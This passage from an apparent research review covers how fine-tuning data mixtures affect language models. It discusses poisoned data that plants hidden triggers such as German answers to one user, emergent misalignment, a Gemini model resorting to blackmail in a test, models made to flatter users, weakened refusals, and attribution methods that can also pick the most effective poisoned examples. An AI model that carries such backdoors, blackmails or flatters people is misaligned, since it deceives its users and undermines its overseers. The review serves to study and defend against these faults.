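Only the honest answers to similar tasks made a large difference. The smaller gaps may be noise, since each setting had just three runs. In the other language experiments, unrelated data had no such effect. Replacing the clean number lists with Alpaca examples left German answers at 0%, and replacing the clean bird names with general instructions left the 19th-century persona almost absent.

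A fault can appear much more often when the clean examples closely match the faulty ones. When 4% of the bird data was archaic, Gemma showed the persona in 32.0% of its answers to Michael if the clean examples were other names from Audubon's book, and in 74.3% if they were the modern names of the birds in the archaic examples. This is probably because the matched examples differ in little except the user's name and the age of the bird's name.

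Unrelated data don't protect a model if matching data are also present. In one set of runs with 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists, 33.6% of the answers to Michael were in German. Replacing half of the clean lists with Alpaca prompts lowered this to 28.4% with answers written by Qwen3-8B, and to 10.4% with Alpaca's own answers.

The backdoor also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B did not learn the backdoor from 400 poisoned lists. With 500, it answered Michael in German 18.0% of the time, and with 1,500, it did so 70.0% of the time. When there were only 500 poisoned lists, too much clean data also weakened the effect. The highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. Clarke and colleagues link this to the number of poisoned examples in a batch, the group of examples that the model processes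 in one training step. The backdoor tended to fail when most batches contained no poisoned examples, although 1,500 poisoned lists still worked with an average of only about one poisoned example every two batches.

### Could an accidental mixture do this?

Each condition is fairly ordinary. Suppose a developer buys customer-service conversations from two companies. Both sets have the same task and format, but one company puts a ticket number at the top of each conversation, and its writers have a slight bad habit. The contrast with the other company's clean conversations would then teach a model to associate the habit with the ticket number. The proportions needn't be unusual either. When Qwen3-8B was trained once on each of a million lists, the backdoor was strongest with anywhere from about 2% to 50% of them poisoned.

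Adding clean data from a different field seems less likely to strengthen a fault than adding clean data for the same task. Legal questions added to faulty medical ones would probably behave more like the Alpaca examples added to number lists, because they don't show the model what a good answer to a medical question looks like. Since the risk comes from sources that are nearly alike, it seems to be a weak argument against cross-domain fine-tuning.

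Clarke and colleagues suggest that the effect could arise when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of them had a hidden fault, its specialist field could become the trigger, and the other models' outputs could act as the clean data. This is possible, but their results suggest the effect would be weaker in that case, because outputs from other fields would match the faulty ones poorly.

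The closest experiment to this used a teacher model deliberately trained to be misaligned when talking to Michael. A student trained on the teacher's number lists for Michael, mixed with the teacher's lists for other users, was misaligned in up to 74.6% of its answers to Michael. When clean lists from the original Qwen3-8B replaced the lists for other users, the peak was 33.6%. A single model that misbehaves only in some settings may therefore be a more dangerous source of training data than a faulty model mixed with a sound one.

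It also matters whether the faulty examples would have done harm without the clean data. The risky financial advice misaligned Qwen3-8B on its own. When Clarke and colleagues put an arbitrary tag on 6,000 of those examples and added 30,000 untagged ordinary instructions, the model gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. Here the clean data hid an existing fault, a pattern known as conditional misalignment. To a developer who tests only ordinary prompts, this would look the same as a case in which the clean data created the fault.

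Nobody yet knows how often homeopathic learning happens in practice. Clarke and colleagues constructed all the poisoned data, and their language experiments used only two small models, nearly always fine-tuned with LoRA. In nine runs, they trained all of Gemma's weights. The model learned to answer Michael in German in all nine, but later stopped completely in six, so the effect may be less stable under full fine-tuning. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

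### Judging training examples one at a time

Even if the effect is rare, it shows that a training example's effect depends on the data it is combined with. A reviewer who reads the poisoned number lists will find nothing wrong with them. Fine-tuning a model on the suspicious batch alone would not reveal the problem either, because the model would give 0% German answers. A trial run can reveal the problem only if it includes the other data for the same task.

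Removing examples to see which ones matter can mislead too. In the calculation above, with ten poisoned examples and one clean one, the trigger's contribution is 0.50. Removing the clean example reduces it to 0.10, while removing one poisoned example reduces it only to 0.497. Anyone who ranked the examples by these changes would blame the clean one. Real datasets have many clean examples, so no single one would stand out like this, but removing a whole clean source could have the same effect.

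There is some evidence of a similar problem in a leading model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The model was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Replacing the answers to small sets of training prompts with another model's answers removed both faults, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not. Perhaps the rest of the data also contained the faults, less visibly, and the new answers counteracted them, which deletion could not do. Engels and Nanda consider seven explanations for such failures, including mild examples that a filter misses, but they don't know which examples carried the faults.

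If so, good answers from another source can either repair or strengthen a fault, depending on which prompts they are paired with. In a more extreme case, Long and Paulo changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which random numbers it learned to predict, though no single number was suspicious.

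## Clean data from several fields: gains, forgetting and conflict

In almost every experiment so far, something in the data was wrong or odd. The argument against cross-domain fine-tuning holds only if mixing clean data from several fields is harmful by itself, or if mixed data is especially likely to contain faults.

Faults in training data are common. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a team at the Chinese technology company ZTE checked the answers in a set of 100,000 training examples, and 7.1% failed. Removing them raised the trained model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 22% to 29%, a gain of about two problems out of 30. But this result, like the labelling errors in benchmarks, doesn't show that mixed data are worse.

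### How fields can conflict

Two fields conflict when a training step that lowers the loss on one raises the loss on the other. Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of the loss is (1, 0) for the first field and (−0.5, 1) for the second, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the weights. A step on one field changes the other field's loss by approximately −0.1 times the inner product of the two gradients. Here the inner product is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so a step on either field raises the other's loss by about 0.05. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines a conflict between two languages as a negative inner product of their gradients.

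| Step on | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| B alone | +0.05 | −0.125 |
| The average of A and B | −0.025 | −0.0375 |

A step on the average improves both fields, though each improves more slowly than it would alone.

The order of training matters because gradients change as the weights move. If they stayed fixed, one step on A and one on B would lower the losses by 0.05 and 0.075, exactly as two average steps would. By the end of a long stage of training on A, A's gradient is close to zero. The first steps on B then hardly affect A's loss, but it climbs as the weights move further away, and there are no examples from A to correct the rise. In a mixture, any rise in A's loss makes A's gradient grow, and later steps bring the loss back down.

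Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They used LoRA to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on four fields, either all together or one after another.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT, one field at a time | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
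| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, one field at a time | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

The researchers report an average gain of 7.4% from SFT on the mixture and an average loss of 23.1% from SFT in sequence. Most of that loss comes from logic, where the score fell by 71%. Except in science, the gains from mixed SFT are about as large as the measurement error. The experiment is therefore better evidence against SFT in sequence than for large benefits from mixing.

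Reinforcement learning worked even better when the model trained on the fields one after another than when it trained on the mixture. It changed the weights far less than SFT did, and its changes for different fields were almost at right angles. In the two-weight example, the inner product would be near zero, so a step on A would hardly affect B.

Researchers disagree about how often fields conflict in practice. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare when training large language models, where the gradients of different tasks usually point in similar directions or are nearly at right angles. However, it formally defines conflict by comparing each task's gradient with the overall gradient, so even A and B don't conflict, because the average step improves both. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found conflicts between chat and mathematics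 during reinforcement learning on mixed data, stronger in some parts of the network than in others.

### What data from other fields add

The case for mixing data goes back to instruction tuning. In 2021, Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a model on dozens of language tasks written as instructions, and it improved at types of tasks that were not in the training data.

Developers of open models have since published tests in which they add or remove one kind of data at a time. In *Tulu 3* (2024), removing the safety examples had little effect on most skills other than safety. Removing the examples written for particular skills lowered scores in mathematics, programming and following instructions.

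Ai2 ran similar tests for its next generation of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The developers started with a general mixture of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more of one kind. The next table gives some results for models that answer without written reasoning.

| Added data | Average of eight tests | Harder mathematics | School arithmetic | Programming | Following instructions |
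|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 6.6 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 14.2 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 54.0 |
| Code | 28.7 | 6.9 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 57.3 |
| Following instructions | 30.7 | 7.9 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 74.1 |
| Safety | 27.0 | 6.5 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 56.0 |
| Real conversations | 30.9 | 6.9 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 59.7 |

Adding data for one skill improved that skill but often made another worse. The effects on other skills were hard to predict. Instruction-following data helped with school arithmetic more than mathematics data did. Safety data lowered the programming score by nine points, although safety had seemed almost independent of other skills in Tülu 3. The starting data were already mixed, so these results show the effect of changing the proportions of an existing mixture. Adding examples also made the training set larger, which may account for some of the gains.

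The ZTE team compared training on a mixture with training on single fields. The mixture contained 44,000 mathematics examples, 17,000 code examples and 89,000 examples of other text. The model trained on it averaged 61.0 on eleven tests, compared with 56.6 for mathematics alone, 54.9 for code alone and 59.3 for other text alone. The last comparison is the fairest because both sets had 150,000 examples. The mixed-data model also matched the code-only model on programming (23.7 against 23.4).

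The team found a conflict between mathematics and code. Training on answers that the model was uncertain about improved mathematics most, while code improved most with predictable answers. The best selection for code raised the programming score to 25.2, but the model then scored 28.3 on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 42.5 for a selection that suited mathematics. The team attributes the conflict to the limited capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, and doesn't know whether larger models have the same problem.

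Mixing fields can also cause little loss in performance. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model built to handle a company's requests. After SFT on all fields together, it closely matched models trained separately on general chat, instruction following and tool use. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model trained itself on four kinds of open-ended task, such as planning and summarising. Training on all four worked better than leaving any one out, and the lead over the best three-task version grew from 0.24 to 1.55 points over three rounds.

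In reinforcement learning, training on a mixture of fields can keep a model from exploiting one scorer. When the Olmo 3 developers rewarded a model only for following exact instructions, it got better at that but worse at ordinary chat. Training on a mixture improved instruction following without harming chat. Models trained on the mixture also earned lower rewards during training than models trained on a single field, but their test results were similar or better, so some of the extra reward in the single-field runs probably didn't reflect real improvement.

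### A comparison of a thousand fine-tuned models

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models under controlled conditions. They started from 12 pretrained models with about 7 billion parameters each and used 10 datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. In the main comparison, each dataset supplied 1,000 examples.

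Low perplexity, meaning that the untuned model already predicted a dataset's text well, was the best predictor of success. Fine-tuning on lower-perplexity datasets tended to improve test scores more, and perplexity mattered more than whether the dataset and the test covered similar subjects. Mathematics data did help with mathematics and code data with code, but one code dataset improved a wider range of tasks than the mathematics datasets did, and training only in English improved results on Japanese and Chinese exams.

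This result fits the evidence that models learn well from text close to what they would write themselves. It also gives developers some reason to be wary of unusual data, even when the data are correct. However, the result is a correlation across only ten datasets, which differ in more than perplexity.

Variety alone doesn't make a dataset good. FLAN, the collection of tasks that Wei and colleagues had used to show the benefits of variety, harmed most results in this comparison. Its answers are often only a word or a label, which may not suit modern tests of conversation and reasoning well.

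The effect of combining datasets also depended on the model. Two datasets with similar benefits in one model could have unrelated or even conflicting effects in another. Using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 did not consistently improve results.

### Forgetting depends on how far the model moves

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning, comes from training in sequence. Fine-tuning always follows an earlier stage of training, so forgetting can occur whether or not the new data are mixed.

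Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model forgets more the further fine-tuning moves its answers from those of the untuned model. They measured this distance by the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y)/p(y)),

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after fine-tuning, and they averaged it over prompts from the new task.

Two models can be equally accurate but differ greatly in this distance. Suppose the untuned model gives one correct wording 60% of the time, another correct wording 20% of the time, and wrong answers 20% of the time. One fine-tuned model cuts the wrong answers to 1% and keeps the two wordings in the same proportion, at 74.25% and 24.75%. Its distance is 0.43. A second model also gives 1% wrong answers but uses the first wording only 1% of the time and the second 98%. Its distance is 2.74, so we expect it to forget more.

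SFT can cause the larger shift if whoever wrote the training answers preferred the second wording. Reinforcement learning rewards both wordings and starts from the model's own answers, so it tends to cause the smaller shift. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, science and tool use, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than models trained with SFT for the same gain on the new task.

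They tested the explanation on a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothes. Distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in language models. When they trained the small network with SFT on correct labels chosen to keep the distance as small as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

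Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They attribute this to training on the model's own current answers. SFT on correct answers from the untuned model still caused a lot of forgetting, but generating new answers with the current model before each pass through the data reduced it substantially. In reinforcement learning, penalizing distance from the untuned model had little effect on the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

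LoRA usually reduces forgetting too. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models scored 0.414 on tests of earlier abilities after full fine-tuning on programming instructions, and 0.509 after LoRA. For mathematics instructions, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.559 and 0.567. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that with some choices of learning rate and LoRA scaling, models forgot more after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, even when the two methods did almost equally well on the new task.

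### Replay of earlier data

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing some of the earlier training data into the new data. This makes sequential training more like training on a mixture, so forgetting is partly a reason to train on mixed data.

Very little replay may be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on text from 12 sources. Replacing 1% of the fine-tuning data with pretraining data largely prevented forgetting, with no cost to performance on the new text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and found that it closely followed the formula

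rise in loss = A·Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E.

Here D is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters in the model, and p is the share of replayed data. The other values are constants fitted separately for each source. More fine-tuning data therefore cause more forgetting, and larger models forget less. Replay at 1% helps by dividing the first term by (1 + 0.01B)ᵅ.

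| Fine-tuning text | B | α | First term divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Scientific papers | 544 | 0.74 | 4 |
| Mathematics exercises | 9,135 | 0.74 | 28 |

Replay helped most with the mathematics exercises, which differ a lot from ordinary web text and cause more forgetting when replay isn't used. So unusual data carry a greater risk of forgetting here, but a small amount of ordinary text can greatly reduce it. These models were small, however, and a low loss on web text doesn't prove that a model has kept every skill.

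Replay can even improve the new skill. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that models with 150 million parameters, when also trained on replayed general web text, learned as much about the target subject as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much target data without replay. In models with 8 billion parameters, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. In *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026), by contrast, general data preserved general skills but did little for the programming skill being taught.

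Replay also lets a developer train faster. A low learning rate (small training steps) reduces forgetting, but Chen, Razin and colleagues found that it kept SFT from reaching the same performance on the new task, even with more passes through the data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replay let very small English models learn Spanish at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

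### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Forgetting can extend to refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on even harmless data can make a chat model refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated this on a larger scale, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

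The choice of data made a large difference. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune seven of the models on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, with three random seeds, which gave 21 runs per dataset.

| Dataset | Runs with weakened refusals |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| CodeAlpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
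| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

Full fine-tuning increased compliance with harmful requests more than LoRA did. The untuned Llama model complied with 0.7% of these requests. After training on the three instruction datasets, the model complied with 34% to 59% under LoRA and 54% to 84% under full fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this distinction from the untuned model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it worked almost perfectly in all 138. But just before the answer began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. This is a correlation,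 but it suggests that fine-tuning weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing.

Instruction data may have done the most damage because it resembles harmful requests more closely. Alpaca's prompts ask for help in much the same way as many harmful requests, and its answers comply at once, while arithmetic problems look different. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful data in a model's internal activity or gradients. Fine-tuning on those examples weakened safety. This would be another case of a model giving a learned answer in a setting that only looks similar.

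The finding about arithmetic isn't settled. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in the same Llama model that kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests. The two teams may have used different training settings or safety tests.

None of this depends on mixing datasets, since each run used only one. Mixing in safety examples is one possible remedy. It did little harm to other skills in Tülu 3, but it reduced programming and instruction-following performance in the Olmo 3 tests.

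### Correct but unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning on true statements can make a model less truthful. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues linked learning new facts during fine-tuning to hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested whether the new facts were the cause. The researchers fine-tuned a model on questions about both facts it already knew and facts it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning.

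The model first learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. As it began to learn the new facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable. This is good evidence that learning the new facts, not fine-tuning in general, caused the drop.

One possible mechanism is that the model gives newly learned answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that learning new facts makes a model more likely to produce the names in those facts' answers, even in irrelevant contexts. The model that called polluted water vermilion made a similar mistake after learning one surprising text.

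Replay works less well for facts than for general text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged a model's recall of the people it had learned about in pretraining, while the new facts took longer to learn. Replaying the old facts only partly prevented the damage.

A specialised dataset is likely to contain many facts that are new to the model, so adding a field does have this drawback, but training on that field alone would too.

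### What a developer can predict before training

A developer can check some of the risks before training. The untuned model's perplexity on a dataset roughly indicates how useful the data will be, and its answers to the dataset's questions show which facts are new to it. After fitting the formula for forgetting to trial runs on similar data, the developer can also use it to predict the loss on pretraining text.

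A model's internal features may help to predict how fine-tuning affects its performance in other fields. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses features from a sparse autoencoder to score how much fine-tuning will change performance in each field, and the scores correlated strongly with the actual changes. The researchers also used the scores to choose the proportions of engineering and law examples added to a small dataset, and the resulting model performed similarly in both fields.

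The best proportions are harder to predict. Small trial models take little compute to train, but according to *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), proportions chosen with them may not suit larger models. Increasing a field's share of the data can even lower a model's scores in that field. When the Olmo 3 developers increased the share of code prompts in preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, the model's programming scores fell.

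A model's refusals need testing after every fine-tuning run. Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed altered the rate of harmful compliance by up to 26 percentage points. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds met the study's ten-point standard for weakened refusals and others didn't. A short trial can still give an early warning. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps.

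## Finding anomalies before and after training

A developer can look for anomalies in single training examples, in the dataset as a whole, in the trained model's internal activity or in its answers. Reading examples one at a time often misses the anomalies that matter, but methods that also examine the model can find some faults that no reader would notice. The argument against mixed data depends on inspection missing the anomalies that matter, so it may be weaker when developers use these methods.

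### Reviewing examples one at a time

The simplest filters apply a fixed rule to each example, such as the OLMo 2 developers' rule against long repeated sequences. To find faults in meaning, developers use a classifier or an LLM judge to score each prompt and answer for the fault, then delete the examples with the worst scores.

Scoring examples with a classifier works well when the fault is visible in the text. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and scored it with WildGuard, a ready-made classifier for harmful requests and answers. WildGuard would score a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time.

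Faults are usually much rarer than that, which makes filtering harder. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are faulty, and a filter flags 95% of the faulty ones and 2% of the rest. It flags 95 faulty examples and 1,998 sound ones, so fewer than one in twenty of the flagged examples is faulty. Deleting 2,000 ordinary examples would do little harm, but if the filter tends to flag unusual text, the developer could lose much of the dialect, old spelling or rare subject matter that made a source worth adding.

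Other faults can't be seen in any single example. Some exist only in combination, like the poisoned lists that Clarke and colleagues mixed with clean ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted subliminal learning to realistic data and tested the attack against 11 defences that work on the data. The attack survived all of them, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. It also worked whichever model wrote the data and whichever model learned from it, so using a different model as the teacher does not protect against it.

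Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters* that LLM judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but struggle when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. They cite experiments by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another through the first model's answers. Some of this transfer still happened after the documents that obviously showed the trait were filtered out.

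### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure the change, but for 6,000 examples that takes 6,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the same change without retraining. The score of example m is

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ,

and a program computes it as follows.

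1. The researcher turns the behaviour into a number, φ. Paulo and colleagues had a misaligned model answer 44 questions ten times each, and an LLM judge scored the answers. They then compared each answer's score with the average for its question.
2. The program computes ∇φ, which records how φ would change with each of the model's weights.
3. For each training example, it computes ∇ℓₘ, the gradient of that example's loss. Training moves the weights against this gradient, hence the minus sign.
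4. It corrects for H, the Hessian, which records how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves in each direction. Where the loss curves sharply, the other examples pull the weights back, so a single example has less effect.
5. It multiplies the three parts together and ranks the examples by the result.

The correction can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two weights and ∇φ is (1, 1). Example A has the loss gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1). Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, including H lowers A's score to 0.5 and leaves B's at 1.

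For a real model, H is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it with a method such as EK-FAC. Another method takes less compute because it leaves out H and compares only the directions of the two gradients. In this example, it would give A and B the same score.

A more exact method, MAGIC, computes a gradient through the entire training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that this gradient shows how slightly changing each example's weight in training would affect one behaviour. Adding up the values for any set of examples then predicts the effect of removing that set. The paper cites results in which these predictions were nearly perfect, and says that the REPLAY technique computes the gradient with about as much computation as the training run itself. But because the method adds up separate effects, it doesn't account for examples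 that matter only in combination.

Evidence on the less computationally demanding approximations is mixed, especially for pretraining data. *IF-Guide* reports that standard influence functions failed to find the records that made models toxic, and that the method had to be adapted to score single tokens. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies of pretraining data had assumed that the method worked as intended. In the paper's tests, the method found relevant examples on average, but their number and kind varied with the phenomenon, model size and version of the method.

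Scores may be more useful for groups of documents than for single ones. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) found document scores too noisy to show which parts of a pretraining corpus supported which abilities, so he�added them up within 576 groups defined by topic and format. Literature scored highly for questions about social situations, and making the model forget literature lowered its results on those questions more than random removals did. For someone fine-tuning on mixed data, this suggests comparing whole sources before trying to pick out bad examples.

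### Which bad-advice examples matter most

Paulo and colleagues used attribution to test whether all bad examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, taken from Wang and colleagues' datasets. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each way of choosing that fifth. The table shows the results for career advice.

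| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing bad advice could therefore make the model worse. Training on the least influential examples alone also misaligned the model, but they seem to have diluted the effect of the others. WildGuard was of little use here because it rated every example in the dataset as unsafe. In the mixture where half the advice was good, filtering by WildGuard worked about as well as filtering by influence.

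The differences were larger when the researchers trained on a small part of the data. One selection of 5%, or 295 examples, led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, and another led to only 20%. Even a random 5% did slightly more damage than the full dataset. A single pass through 1% of the examples had little effect. But when the researchers repeated the most influential 1% until the model had taken the usual number of training steps, those 59 examples produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced almost none.

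These results make it hard to defend any percentage of bad data as safe, because the same number of bad examples can do very different amounts of damage. Part of the difference comes from how well the model learned to give bad advice within the training subject. It did so slightly less than 80% of the time after training on the least influential fifth of the data, compared with about 95% after training on all of it.

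A list of the worst examples for one model has limited use for another. All the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models became misaligned, but they differed in which examples mattered most. For car advice, the correlation between two models' rankings was usually between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, the effect was generally smaller.

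They also could not explain why some examples matter more. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but the correlation was only moderate. An example's length and the model's loss on it predicted little about its influence. Someone reading the dataset for the worst advice would probably not pick the most influential examples.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

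Attribution usually starts from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, but Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict behaviours before training. They did the work for Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models and training data and so has a commercial interest in the results.

They studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training on such data shifts a model towards

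π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the probability of answer y to prompt x before training, r is the reward implied by the preferences, and β sets how strongly training discourages change. The reward includes anything that preferred answers happen to have in common. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain web links, and the preferences imply an extra reward of 1 for a link. With β at 0.5, the odds of a link rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, so 28% of answers would contain one. The developer may never have wanted more links.

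In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, researchers looked for such patterns by running the preference pairs through a model that had not yet trained on them. They used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active and a statistical test to find those that differed most between preferred and rejected answers. The paper reports that the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what training changed (R² = 0.9).

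Most of the tests used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for its Olmo models. Training on Dolci improved general ability but made models comply with more harmful requests, particularly requests framed as fiction. The researchers traced part of this increase to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI that has to find a dealer in a fictional world without ethics. After the researchers corrected for these pairs, training produced similar gains in ability without the loss of safety.

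The method also found behaviors that nobody had thought to test for. Models learned to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although general tests of flattery showed almost no change. They also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. On sensitive subjects, they gave more links to sources, almost all of them invented. The remedies only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery, so finding a fault in the data doesn't guarantee that it can be fixed.

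Bhalla and colleagues also planted faults, rewriting the answers to 5% of prompts in both the supervised and the preference data to show one of five traits, including overconfidence and mentions of goblins. A model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, in unrelated contexts. They compared four remedies: inoculation prompts, steering the model's internal activity during training, subtracting the trait from the reward, and leaving out of training the tokens that showed the trait. All four substantially reduced the traits overall, but leaving out tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits, which don't depend on a few words.

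Much of this work depended on public data. Ai2 releases the preferred and rejected answers, intermediate versions of its models and the training recipes, so the researchers could change one part and compare the result with the official model. A developer who fine-tunes a company's closed model can inspect the data they add in detail, but usually not the data from earlier training stages.

Correcting an example can work better than deleting it. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes a similar loss of refusals in OLMo 2 7B. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, flagged the preference pairs responsible. Deleting those pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, while swapping their "preferred" and "rejected" labels reduced it by 78%. The probe also outperformed gradient-based methods and LLM judges at a tenth of the cost, once trained.

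### Replacing one per cent of a poisoned dataset

In November 2026, Rosser and colleagues tested attribution on the phantom transfer attack, which filters can't stop. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of their post, gives the main figures. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model answered ordinary prompts while instructed to like Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. A second copy of the model was trained on 4,000 of these answers. Each poisoned answer was paired with a clean answer to the same prompt.

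One method, GradDiff, found the hidden subject for each of four targets without a description of what to look for. It identified features for US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling.

The researchers then used several methods to choose which answers to replace with their clean counterparts. Before any replacement, the trained model mentioned the target in 63% of its answers. They also ran the test in reverse, replacing half of a clean dataset with poisoned answers.

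| Method of choosing | Mentions after cleaning 1% of the poisoned data | Mentions after poisoning 50% of the clean data |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic (their new method) | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| LLM judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random | 61% | 0% |

Half of the trait depended on about 1% of the poisoned answers, and a judge that read the text was not much better than chance at finding them. The reverse test is less comforting, because the tool that worked best for removing the poison also worked best for planting it. Half a dataset of well-chosen poisoned answers had slightly more effect than a full dataset of poisoned answers, while half a dataset of randomly chosen ones had no effect.

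Cleaning real data this way would be much harder. Rosser and colleagues describe the methods as expensive and slow, and the methods may be difficult to apply to the largest models. They also call phantom transfer an "unrealistically favourable proxy task", because it is unusually easy to estimate how a change in its data affects training. Their first results in more realistic settings were negative. A developer would also rarely have a clean version of every suspicious answer, although another model could write one.

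### Internal features as an early warning

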